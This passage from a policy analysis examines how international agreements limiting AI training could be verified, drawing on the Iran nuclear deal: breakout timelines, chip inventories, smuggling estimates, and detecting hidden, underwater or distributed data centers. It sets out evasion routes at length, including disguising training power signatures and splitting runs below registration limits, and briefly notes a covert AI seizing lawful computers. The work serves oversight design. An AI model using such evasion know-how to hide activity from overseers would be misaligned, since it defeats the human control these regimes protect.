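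However, governments with their own large data centers can respond to a breakout by restarting their own training, an option the six powers did not have against Iran. If two countries are about equally advanced, the one that breaks out openly gets hardly any head start before the other begins racing it. A secret run could give it a lead of months. Secret training is therefore the greater danger if governments mainly fear falling behind a rival.

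That reasoning fails if they fear the technology itself. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone, so a second country joining the race would only make things worse. In Gan's model, this fear could weaken the agreement, because a government restarts only if the position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and the added risk of catastrophe. Its threat to join a race therefore becomes less believable the more dangerous it thinks the race would be.

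The kind of agreement matters as much as the motive:

| Kind of agreement | Time for an open breakout | Greater danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance notice of large runs, with no limit on size | Not applicable, since announced runs are allowed | Secret runs, on declared or hidden chips |
| Limit on training, with chips in normal use | Days to weeks | Open breakout, unless rivals can deter it or catch up |
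| Limit on training, with chips locked or rewired | As long as it takes to undo the changes | Depends on how well the locks work |
| Chips and chip factories dismantled | A decade or more | Hidden chips |

The first row is close to the example in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in which the United States and China would announce and monitor every training run above a certain size but could train whatever they liked. This would protect them against surprise, so hiding a run is the only violation that matters. The last row most resembles Iran under the 2015 deal, when strict limits on declared plants made a secret plant more attractive.

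A government that wants to cheat quietly will look for the weakest check. Baker and colleagues point out that it only has to get past one, so monitoring is about as good as its least reliable part. Stricter checks on declared data centers would do little good if hidden chips remained easy to use, and the reverse is also true.

Declared data centers may well be the weaker part if the limit is low. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chip time is enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues' limit, every 29 days. Inspectors who could account for 99% of the work might still miss it. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that small violations can be lost in statistical noise. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit.

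A hidden project starts with far fewer chips, so it is usually slower. A government with 1,000 undeclared H100s could break the 10^24 limit in a month but would need eight years to reach 10^26. How many chips a government could realistically hide is much disputed. Secret chips don't have to be in one building, so Baker and colleagues count a large scattered collection under one owner as a single cluster.

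### How much warning a secret run allows

Detecting a secret run and responding to it must together take less time than the cheat needs. Gan calculates how that time changes during a pause in which two countries stop improving their models. Gan calls a secret advance a "breakout", whereas in the nuclear debate the word usually means an open one. The country in second place starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes work on the first day, it catches up with the leader's frozen model in 12 months. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months, because its computing power has kept growing.

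A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start.

Gan also asks how much monitoring the two governments would pay for. In the main example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating at first, because a government that is caught loses the benefits of the pause. As the window for catching a cheat shrinks, the same deterrence requires more spending on monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the governments. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

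A 32% chance of detection may be enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cheating would succeed 51% of the time even with the most monitoring that the two governments would be willing to buy at the start. That success rate might be tolerable in an ordinary trade dispute, but it would be unacceptable to anyone who thinks a single success could end in human extinction.

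These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of them. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. Yet in the same simulation, a second-place country that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The shrinking window is the more reliable result because it requires only growing computing power and a fixed target.

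### Where chips resemble nuclear material

AI chips are scarce because few companies can make them, and this would help inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China has the beginnings of its own supply chain, but a secret factory for advanced chips would still be extremely hard to build. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, as the IAEA counted Iran's centrifuge rotors.

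In other ways, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they do the processing and can be reused. The closest thing to uranium in AI is training data, which anyone can copy. Inspectors in Iran tracked both machines and material, but inspectors under an AI agreement would track only the chips.

Uranium is also easier to track than chips because it is fairly rare and gives off radiation, which Baker calls unusual advantages. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin more than 16 years after Iran had demolished the site. Chips leave no such traces, so a late inspection may find very little once the owners have moved their equipment out of a building.

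A bigger difference is how much equipment would remain legal. Iran was allowed to enrich uranium with 5,060 old centrifuges at one plant. Most AI proposals would let companies keep running enormous numbers of powerful chips. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the military. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out a forbidden training run might also learn how fast a country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis.

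Daley compares this with two older problems. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who goes inside to find out may see valuable trade secrets. AI data centers are as conspicuous as silos when they are large, but as with fermenters, it is hard to tell from outside what they are doing.

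AI training also differs from enrichment in what it produces. Once Iran had enriched enough uranium for one bomb, it would have needed nearly as much work again to enrich enough for a second, and other governments could have tried to seize or bury the first batch. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country quickly and at almost no cost, and bombing the data center afterwards does not destroy the copies. Other governments could still limit how many copies run at once by destroying or cutting off chips, but they could no longer undo the training. Daley concludes that governments get no warning if they discover a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

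This gives an AI agreement a stricter deadline than the nuclear agreement had. After enriching its uranium, Iran would still have had to build a weapon. A developer would probably want to refine and test a new model, but could start using it almost immediately.

### Training takes less computing power every year

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, unlike the work needed to enrich uranium. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed a little over 1,000 in 2024. Each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given ability by almost three-quarters a year.

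If the threefold trend continued, then in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24. Training it on 1,000 chips would take a month instead of eight years. It would also be legal under Scher and colleagues' limit, unless the parties had lowered the limit by then.

The trend is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at once. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that AI systems doing AI research could speed up the trend.

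Scher and colleagues would respond by lowering the limits when necessary and banning research into more efficient training. They admit that research bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that without one, the largest cluster inspectors can safely ignore would shrink to a third of its size each year. After two years, two H100s could do what 16 do now, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

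Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing power can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models so that governments can prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap and widespread. They suggest limits on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain more time.

A tenfold drop in the price of using AI does not mean that a secret project could train an equivalent model with a tenth of the chips, although news reports often conflate cheaper use with more efficient training. The price of an answer depends on the model's size, the chips, the software that runs it and the seller's profit margin. A developer can use extra computing power to train a small model that is cheap to run, so the price per answer falls while the FLOP needed for training rises.

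Reducing the computing power needed to run a model creates a danger, because someone with a stolen or copied model could run more of it on the same hardware. It also weakens limits on training. Daley notes that some models perform better when they spend more computing power on each problem, so their abilities can grow without a new training run.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Baker's 2023 study makes the strongest case for learning from nuclear arms control. Companies and governments would worry about revealing where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs would be no higher than those governments already accept for nuclear inspections. The best nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones,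 so a limited system for verifying AI agreements could be worth building before anyone agrees to strict limits.

These conclusions hold only if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data. Baker also thought that governments were less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification because they did not yet consider AI as urgent a threat.

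Daley accepts the comparison only as a source of methods, calling it "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended on each side being able to destroy the other and neither being able to escape that by building more weapons. If a lead in AI could give one country a lasting advantage, that country might have no reason to accept limits, however good the inspections were.

Daley also expects better monitoring to create problems. Analysis that reveals a forbidden training run could also expose a rival's research schedule, so governments would share less data. Opponents of the agreement would then point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year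 did not ban underground tests.

Baker and Daley disagree less than this suggests. Baker asks whether inspections could work if governments wanted an agreement, while Daley doubts that the leading country would want one. The nuclear record helps with Baker's question, especially by showing that inspectors must look beyond declared sites. It helps little with Daley's, because the nuclear powers could usually assume that a few extra missiles would not decide the contest, and nobody can yet assume that about a few extra months of AI training.

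## Accounting for AI chips and the value of an undeclared share

Inspectors under an AI agreement could search for hidden data centers. They could also count AI chips closely enough that nobody has enough spare ones to fill such a site. Scher and Thiergart would do both but expect the count to be more reliable. A secret data center may be hard to spot, and engineers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building. Chips come from a small number of factories, and a data center can't train anything without them.

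The 2015 Iran deal rested on similar reasoning. Inspectors could not search every warehouse in Iran, so they counted the rotor tubes that any secret enrichment plant would need.

### Following a chip from the factory to the scrapyard

The count is a simple balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips that inspectors have located

Scher and Thiergart would begin by locating the existing chips. Owners would declare them, inspectors would visit the data centers to count them, and security cameras would then show whether anyone removed any. This needs no new technology, so it could start as soon as governments let foreign inspectors in. Inspectors would also have to record each chip's model, because Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100.

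The count of new chips would start at the factory, and owners would then register every sale and move. If 1,000 chips left a factory for a data center in Malaysia and only 900 arrived, inspectors would know which shipment to ask about.

Between visits, the chips' response times could help to show where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip answers queries from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it and cannot be in Beijing. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

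The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. If engineers extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Beijing. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. The method may also reveal only a chip's general location. That protects the owner's secrets, but a chip moved to a secret building across town might still pass the check.

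Inspectors would also have to confirm that owners destroy the chips they report as scrapped. If chips last about five years and the total stock is steady, owners will scrap about a fifth of it every year. A government that faked the scrapping of 1% of these chips could supply a hidden project indefinitely.

| Step | AI chips | Closest measure in Iran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial inventory | Owners declare chips and inspectors count them | Iran listed its rotor tubes and bellows, and the IAEA counted them |
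| Production | Inspectors count chips as they leave the factory | The IAEA followed ore concentrate and monitored the machines that made rotor parts |
| Transfers | Owners register each sale and move | The Security Council approved most nuclear-related imports |
| Location | Visits, cameras and signals from the chips | Seals, cameras and daily access to Natanz on request |
| Disposal | Inspectors watch owners destroy chips | Iran could take centrifuges out of storage only to replace broken ones |

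Compared with centrifuges, AI chips are easiest to account for at the production stage. Iran shut the IAEA out of its centrifuge workshops. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where inspectors could keep counting them even if China expelled inspectors from its own territory. China could still shut inspectors out of the factories that make Chinese chips.

The other steps look harder for AI chips than they were in Iran. One government organization ran Iran's centrifuges, while AI chips belong to many companies, universities and resellers. A hidden AI project also has fewer stages at which outsiders could catch it, since it mainly has to acquire chips and run them. In the earlier hypothetical example, cutting five stages to two lowered the chance of detection from 83% to 51%.

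### What an AI procurement channel would review

Under the Iranian procurement channel, an unapproved purchase was a violation regardless of its purpose. A similar channel for AI could review sales of AI chips, the servers that contain them, and the machines used to make them.

Members of an agreement would first have to define an AI chip, which would give sellers a reason to design products just below the limit. Nvidia, for example, developed its H20 chip to comply with earlier US export limits. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

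The number of sales would be another problem, because the Iranian channel handled only about ten proposals a year and an AI channel would cover one of the world's largest industries. It would probably have to register routine sales automatically and review only doubtful ones, such as large orders through a new reseller. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, supports that priority. American rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS finds gaps in enforcement and wants stricter checks on intermediaries.

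The channel would also have to cover rented computing. US rules generally let Chinese customers use restricted chips in data centers outside China, so a register of owners and locations would not show who was using the chips.

Several things could then be violations in themselves:

- holding more than a small number of unregistered AI chips
- selling or moving registered chips without notice
- disabling a location check
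- refusing an inspection

Inspectors who found a warehouse full of unregistered chips would not have to prove what anyone had trained on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a lack of cooperation as a procedural violation, and that other governments could presume the uncooperative government was hiding a more serious one.

Today's export controls are weaker than an agreement like the Iranian one because they bind only one side. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly. Under such an agreement, China would break the rules by accepting the chips.

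### Chips made before the agreement

A register works best for chips made after it is set up. For older chips, inspectors would need sales records, many of which end at a reseller in a third country.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. That year, journalists interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The methods were often simple. Sellers used foreign shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025).

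The most thorough public estimate, by Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100e of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two calculations. For the first, it added up the chips described as diverted or missing in court cases and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling raised the total to about 530,000 H100e. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and got about 700,000.

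The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at an 80% rate.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent servers on to China. The indictment specifically describes $510 million worth of servers reaching China in April and May 2025. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's count, including these, are still unproven in court. A much smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

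The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them in the company's data centers. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, in storage or somewhere else. They amount to about 111,000 H100e, so an error in one importer's records can be large enough to matter.

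C4ADS (2026) examined Megaspeed's ownership and found possible ties to China, but no proof of where the missing chips went. Its September study traced restricted chips in public records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of these chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Separately, 50 shipments worth $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments' value is about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. Public records can give inspectors leads, but they are a poor basis for estimating the total, which C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate.

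Other estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total smuggled through 2025 at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's uses parts of CNAS's method.

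The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could include them in its declaration, but other governments could not check whether it had. According to Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the estimated range for smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China had declared 1.6 million H100e, the declaration might have been complete or might have left out more than a million.

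Chinese inspectors would need equally good records from the United States. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, so a 1% error in its records would hide several times as many chips as the same error in China's records.

### One percent of 200 million

The gap could grow along with the world's stock of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of that forecast. If the stock kept growing at the forecast rate, it would pass 200 million during 2028.

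With 200 million H100e in the world, a 1% error is 2 million, about as much as China's whole stock in 2025. Even if inspectors located 99.9%, they would be missing 200,000.

Some of the chips would be missing for innocent reasons. Owners throw away broken chips without recording it, spare parts sit in warehouses, and companies go bankrupt. Inspectors therefore could not treat every missing chip as evidence of cheating, and a government that wanted to hide chips could blame poor records.

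In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the US research group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario built around this problem and meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lawful computing power keeps growing, but regulators hold back research into better algorithms, and developers have to publish what they discover. One branch follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, roughly 0.25% of the world's 200 million or so.

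The group's supplement on covert projects gives a wider range, according to a commenter who quotes it on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post about further research. A competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance of later detection. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

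The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to 2025 is equivalent to 1.3% to 7% of the world's stock, almost entirely above the AI Futures Project's range. The two aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI counts chips that went to many separate buyers over two years, including some that investigators later traced. Still, the AI Futures Project's range looks plausible only if governments control chips much better than they have so far.

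### What a hidden share can do

Whether half a million H100e is a lot depends on what the agreement limits. Under a fixed limit on training, it is enormous. A project with 500,000 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half. A thousand H100s could reach it in a month, and they would be only 0.0005% of a stock of 200 million. No realistic inventory could rule out a gap that small, so enforcing a limit this low would require other ways of finding hidden chips, or much smaller stocks.

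The AI Futures Project asks whether the hidden project could overtake everyone else. It estimates that a tenfold cut in the computing power available for AI research would slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a factor of six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the effect compounds, a hundredfold cut would slow it by a factor of 36.

The table applies this rule to hidden projects of several sizes and compares them with a lawful developer that has 15% of the world's chips, or 30 million H100e. Stretching the rule this far makes the results very rough.

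| Hidden H100e | Share of 200 million | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | How much slower than the lawful developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 14 days | 49 times (15–92) |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 days | 24 times (9–40) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2 days | 10 times (5–15) |
| 2 million | 1% | 1.4 days | 8 times (4–12) |

An online discussion of the scenario supports the view that a project with less than 1% of the world's computing power would fall far behind. A reader worked out that the secret Chinese project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, and objected that it was taking more than ten years to do about one year's work. The AI Futures Project accepted the slow pace and attributed it to the secret project's shortage of chips. It also said that by 2040 governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to inventions such as reliable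 lie detectors. It thought governments would very probably have found a project of that size even without those inventions.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because a secret project that starts in 2030 and finishes in 2044 would need to work only 1.4 times as fast to finish in 2040. With 1.5 million H100e, the supplement's median before detection, the same rule makes the project more than twice as fast, so it would finish around 2036. A larger project would also be easier to detect, but the outcome depends heavily on an estimate that the group itself considers uncertain.

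Chips also wear out, and another reader thought most would fail after about five years. In that case, a project running until 2044 on chips from 2029 would have to replace them at least twice, after inspectors had begun counting chips at the factories.

### Published algorithms and declared models

The AI Futures Project's own earlier post on competition between the United States and China gives a reason to doubt that a small share means a slow project. In it, the group wrote that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1%, but it still expected China to be only three to six months behind. It argued that computing power matters most when it is concentrated in one project, and a government could pool its hidden chips, which competing companies do not do.

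By the rule in the table, a developer with 1% should work about eight times more slowly than one with 15%. The actual gap is small, probably because followers can copy the leaders by reading published research and studying their models. Catching up therefore takes far fewer resources than going first.

A hidden project could copy in the same way, and Plan A would make this easier by requiring developers to publish their methods. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post about the scenario, describes an imagined breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning while it works. In that example, companies worldwide quickly notice the published method, which would also be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

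The AI Futures Project answers that this is why Plan A relies on adding chips rather than on better algorithms, since a secret project would get the algorithms but not the chips. The AI Futures Project would also like to encourage methods that work well only at a large scale and so help only lawful developers. It is an open question whether enough research leads to such methods. One participant in the discussion thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depended on scale, while another feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware.

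The answer is convincing only if regulators can slow the research. Suppose instead that the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the trend that Scher and Thiergart cite. A project with 500,000 H100e has a sixtieth of the lawful developer's 30 million. After less than four years, it could match that developer's current model with a training run of the same length.

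The secret project might not have to train such a model. It could start from the best model its country had declared, or steal another country's. In the scenario, governments resume development in January 2030, only once they are confident they can prevent theft. AI Futures Project says they should stay paused for longer if they are not confident, and one of its main research questions is how to tell early whether theft is preventable.

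Another route is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A secret project could do this through an ordinary customer account, without stealing anything. The AI Futures Project has proposed countermeasures but wants better ways to limit how much a project can gain.

Copying can take a hidden project close to the declared frontier but not beyond it. To go further, the project has to do its own research with its own chips, and its shortage of chips limits that research. The shortage therefore gives better protection if governments stop well short of dangerous abilities than if they allow AI systems as good as top human experts, as in Plan A, because the secret project would then start with such systems and could use them for its research.

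### If governments cut lawful computing

Some critics of Plan A would rather destroy many of the existing chips and the factories that make them. If that reduced lawful computing from 200 million H100e to 2 million, a hidden stock of 500,000 would rise from 0.25% to 20% of the world's total.

The AI Futures Project considers this a serious drawback. It thinks 100,000 hidden processors would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a larger one in a world without a chip industry. By 2040, a secret project in that world might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient while negotiations over restarting AI development dragged on. It might then be a few years from automating AI research. The group still does not think it is obvious which plan is safer, and says dismantling might turn out to be as good as Plan A or better.

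A critic in the same discussion was much less worried. The critic argued that governments willing to wreck their own chip industries would be so afraid of AI that they might not want a secret project, and would probably bomb one if they found it. The critic put the chance that spies would expose such a project at over 70%. Even a successful project would have few other computers or robots to take over, so it would have to build an industry that other countries could see. Under Plan A, the project might instead use its AI to seize part of the huge stock of lawful computers.

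The weakest part of this argument is its prediction that neither government would try to cheat. Another participant replied that having a slightly better AI than its rival gives a government an advantage even when both consider the technology dangerous, so each still has a reason to cheat.

The argument about time is stronger. Once the factories are gone, a hidden stock can only shrink, because chips fail, owners sell them to buy-back programs, and new officials reveal where they are. Under Plan A, the lawful stock keeps growing, so a fixed hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total. But inspectors have to account for tens of millions of new H100e every year, and even a small error rate could let the hidden project replace the chips it loses.

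## Finding and inspecting a hidden data center

Any count of AI chips will probably leave some unaccounted for, so inspectors would also need ways to find the buildings where those chips run. A large data center is much easier to notice than an enrichment plant. A hundred thousand H100s need about 65 times as much electricity as the centrifuges in Holdren's example, which could enrich enough uranium for at least 15 bombs a year.

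### What a data center gives away

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim 2023), a study of the data center industry, lists the power capacity of a standard Nvidia server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts. That comes to about 13 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 chips, 130 MW for 100,000 and 640 MW for 500,000, not counting cooling or the switches that connect the servers. A single site with 500,000 H100s, the size of the secret project in *AI 2040*, would be about the fifth largest by power on Epoch AI's list of known AI data centers. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. At the efficiency of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site on that list, matching 500,000 H100s would take about 420 MW.

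| Signal | What it can detect, and at what size | What looks similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity use | A large, steady load, noticeable to a utility at 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s) | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
| Cooling equipment | Cooling towers or large chillers, usually visible from about 10,000 H100s | Below that size, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
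| Heat | Which chillers and transformers are working, at large sites | Cryptocurrency mines and other heavy users of power |
| Construction | Land clearing, substations and rows of generators, mainly above 50–100 MW | Warehouses and factories |
| Suppliers | Unusual imports or payments; depends on the records more than the size | Ordinary data centers |
| Staff | People who know about the site; more likely as the workforce grows | Other secret government or commercial computing |
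| Noise and vibration | Running machinery, even underground, but only from nearby | Any building with large compressors or fans |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how these signals fade as a site shrinks. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters but need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with several stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

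*Breakout and Sneakout* bases its estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW on a single test. In that test, a researcher's image-recognition program found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but cooling equipment isn't always visible, even at large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

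Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match for an AI data center. The US government has identified 137 of them, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, a former bitcoin mine in Texas now holds the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. Thermal satellites can show that such a site is busy. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image in which analysts could see which substations and cooling units were under load, but not what the computers were calculating. A government could also generate its own electricity, so the local utility would have nothing to report.

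The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellites are good for following the construction of data centers but poorly suited to finding them from scratch. Epoch AI starts from news reports, permits and company announcements as well as images. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and it says many sites under 100 MW are missing. Few of the owners are trying to hide their sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government were trying to, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

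Electricity use is more informative once inspectors have located a site. About once a second during training, chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter on the building's supply. In simulations, it recognized at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the program caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, that disguise raised the computing power needed by 93% to 267%.

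Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar cycle also sets off the detector. A meter could therefore help inspectors decide whether a suspicious site deserves a closer look, but they would first have to find the site by other means.

### Underwater data centers

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser asked whether a government could hide a major training run on the seabed. They reviewed the underwater data centers that companies have built and compared them with sites on land. They also estimated what it would take to train a model on 100,000 H100s underwater and what signals the site would give off. Their estimates are rough, and nobody has tested the detection methods on a site of that size.

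The imagined underwater cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods. Existing underwater data centers are far smaller. The one Microsoft ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kilowatts and had no graphics processors. Supplying the power would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and seawater makes cooling easier than on land.

Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Some faults don't need a technician, but common repairs include reseating a network connector or cleaning dust off an optical fiber, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. The operator would have to raise the pod or install many spare connections.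 Teague and colleagues think only a well-funded government that valued secrecy above cost and speed would try.

They consider three ways of detecting such a site:

- **Heat.** In a calm lake, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so thinly that the change would disappear among natural variations.
- **Sound.** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. An underwater microphone would need to be within roughly 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably need sonar to confirm what they had heard.
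- **Satellite images.** Neither cameras nor radar can see pods 35 meters down, but both can watch the shipyards and vessels needed to install them. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle heavy power cables. Repairs would keep bringing ships back to the site.

Detection is most likely during construction and maintenance. But a cable laid before the agreement, or as part of ordinary commercial work, might attract no attention.

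Teague and colleagues conclude that cheating would be harder on the seabed than at an underground site or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. This is reassuring only about the sea, since the easier options are on land. Their estimates also assume a single cluster of 100,000 H100s. The conclusion is less certain for a small site that does part of a larger training run, because a few thousand chips would need far fewer pods and repairs.

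### One training run at many sites

Developers can split a training run across data centers. Each site trains on different data, and the sites regularly combine their results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government could easily afford it.

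But more sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose they would have a 90% chance of finding a single large site. With 20 small sites, each found or missed independently, the cheat is less likely to be caught only if each site has less than an 11% chance of discovery. That is plausible if inspectors rely on satellites, but less so if one discovery leads to others through shared suppliers, staff or network connections.

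In a more extreme version of this problem, a cheat could keep thousands of groups of chips, each just below the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s, and connect them over the internet. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny doing anything forbidden. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and colleagues' draft, responds to this problem in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). It proposes also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, which would close part of this gap. In MIRI's simulations, this rule nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites.

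Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI expects the initial chip count to leave few spare chips for them. It also argues that a cheater could not be sure that every technician who sets up or repairs the equipment would keep quiet, and that inspectors who found one site might trace the rest.

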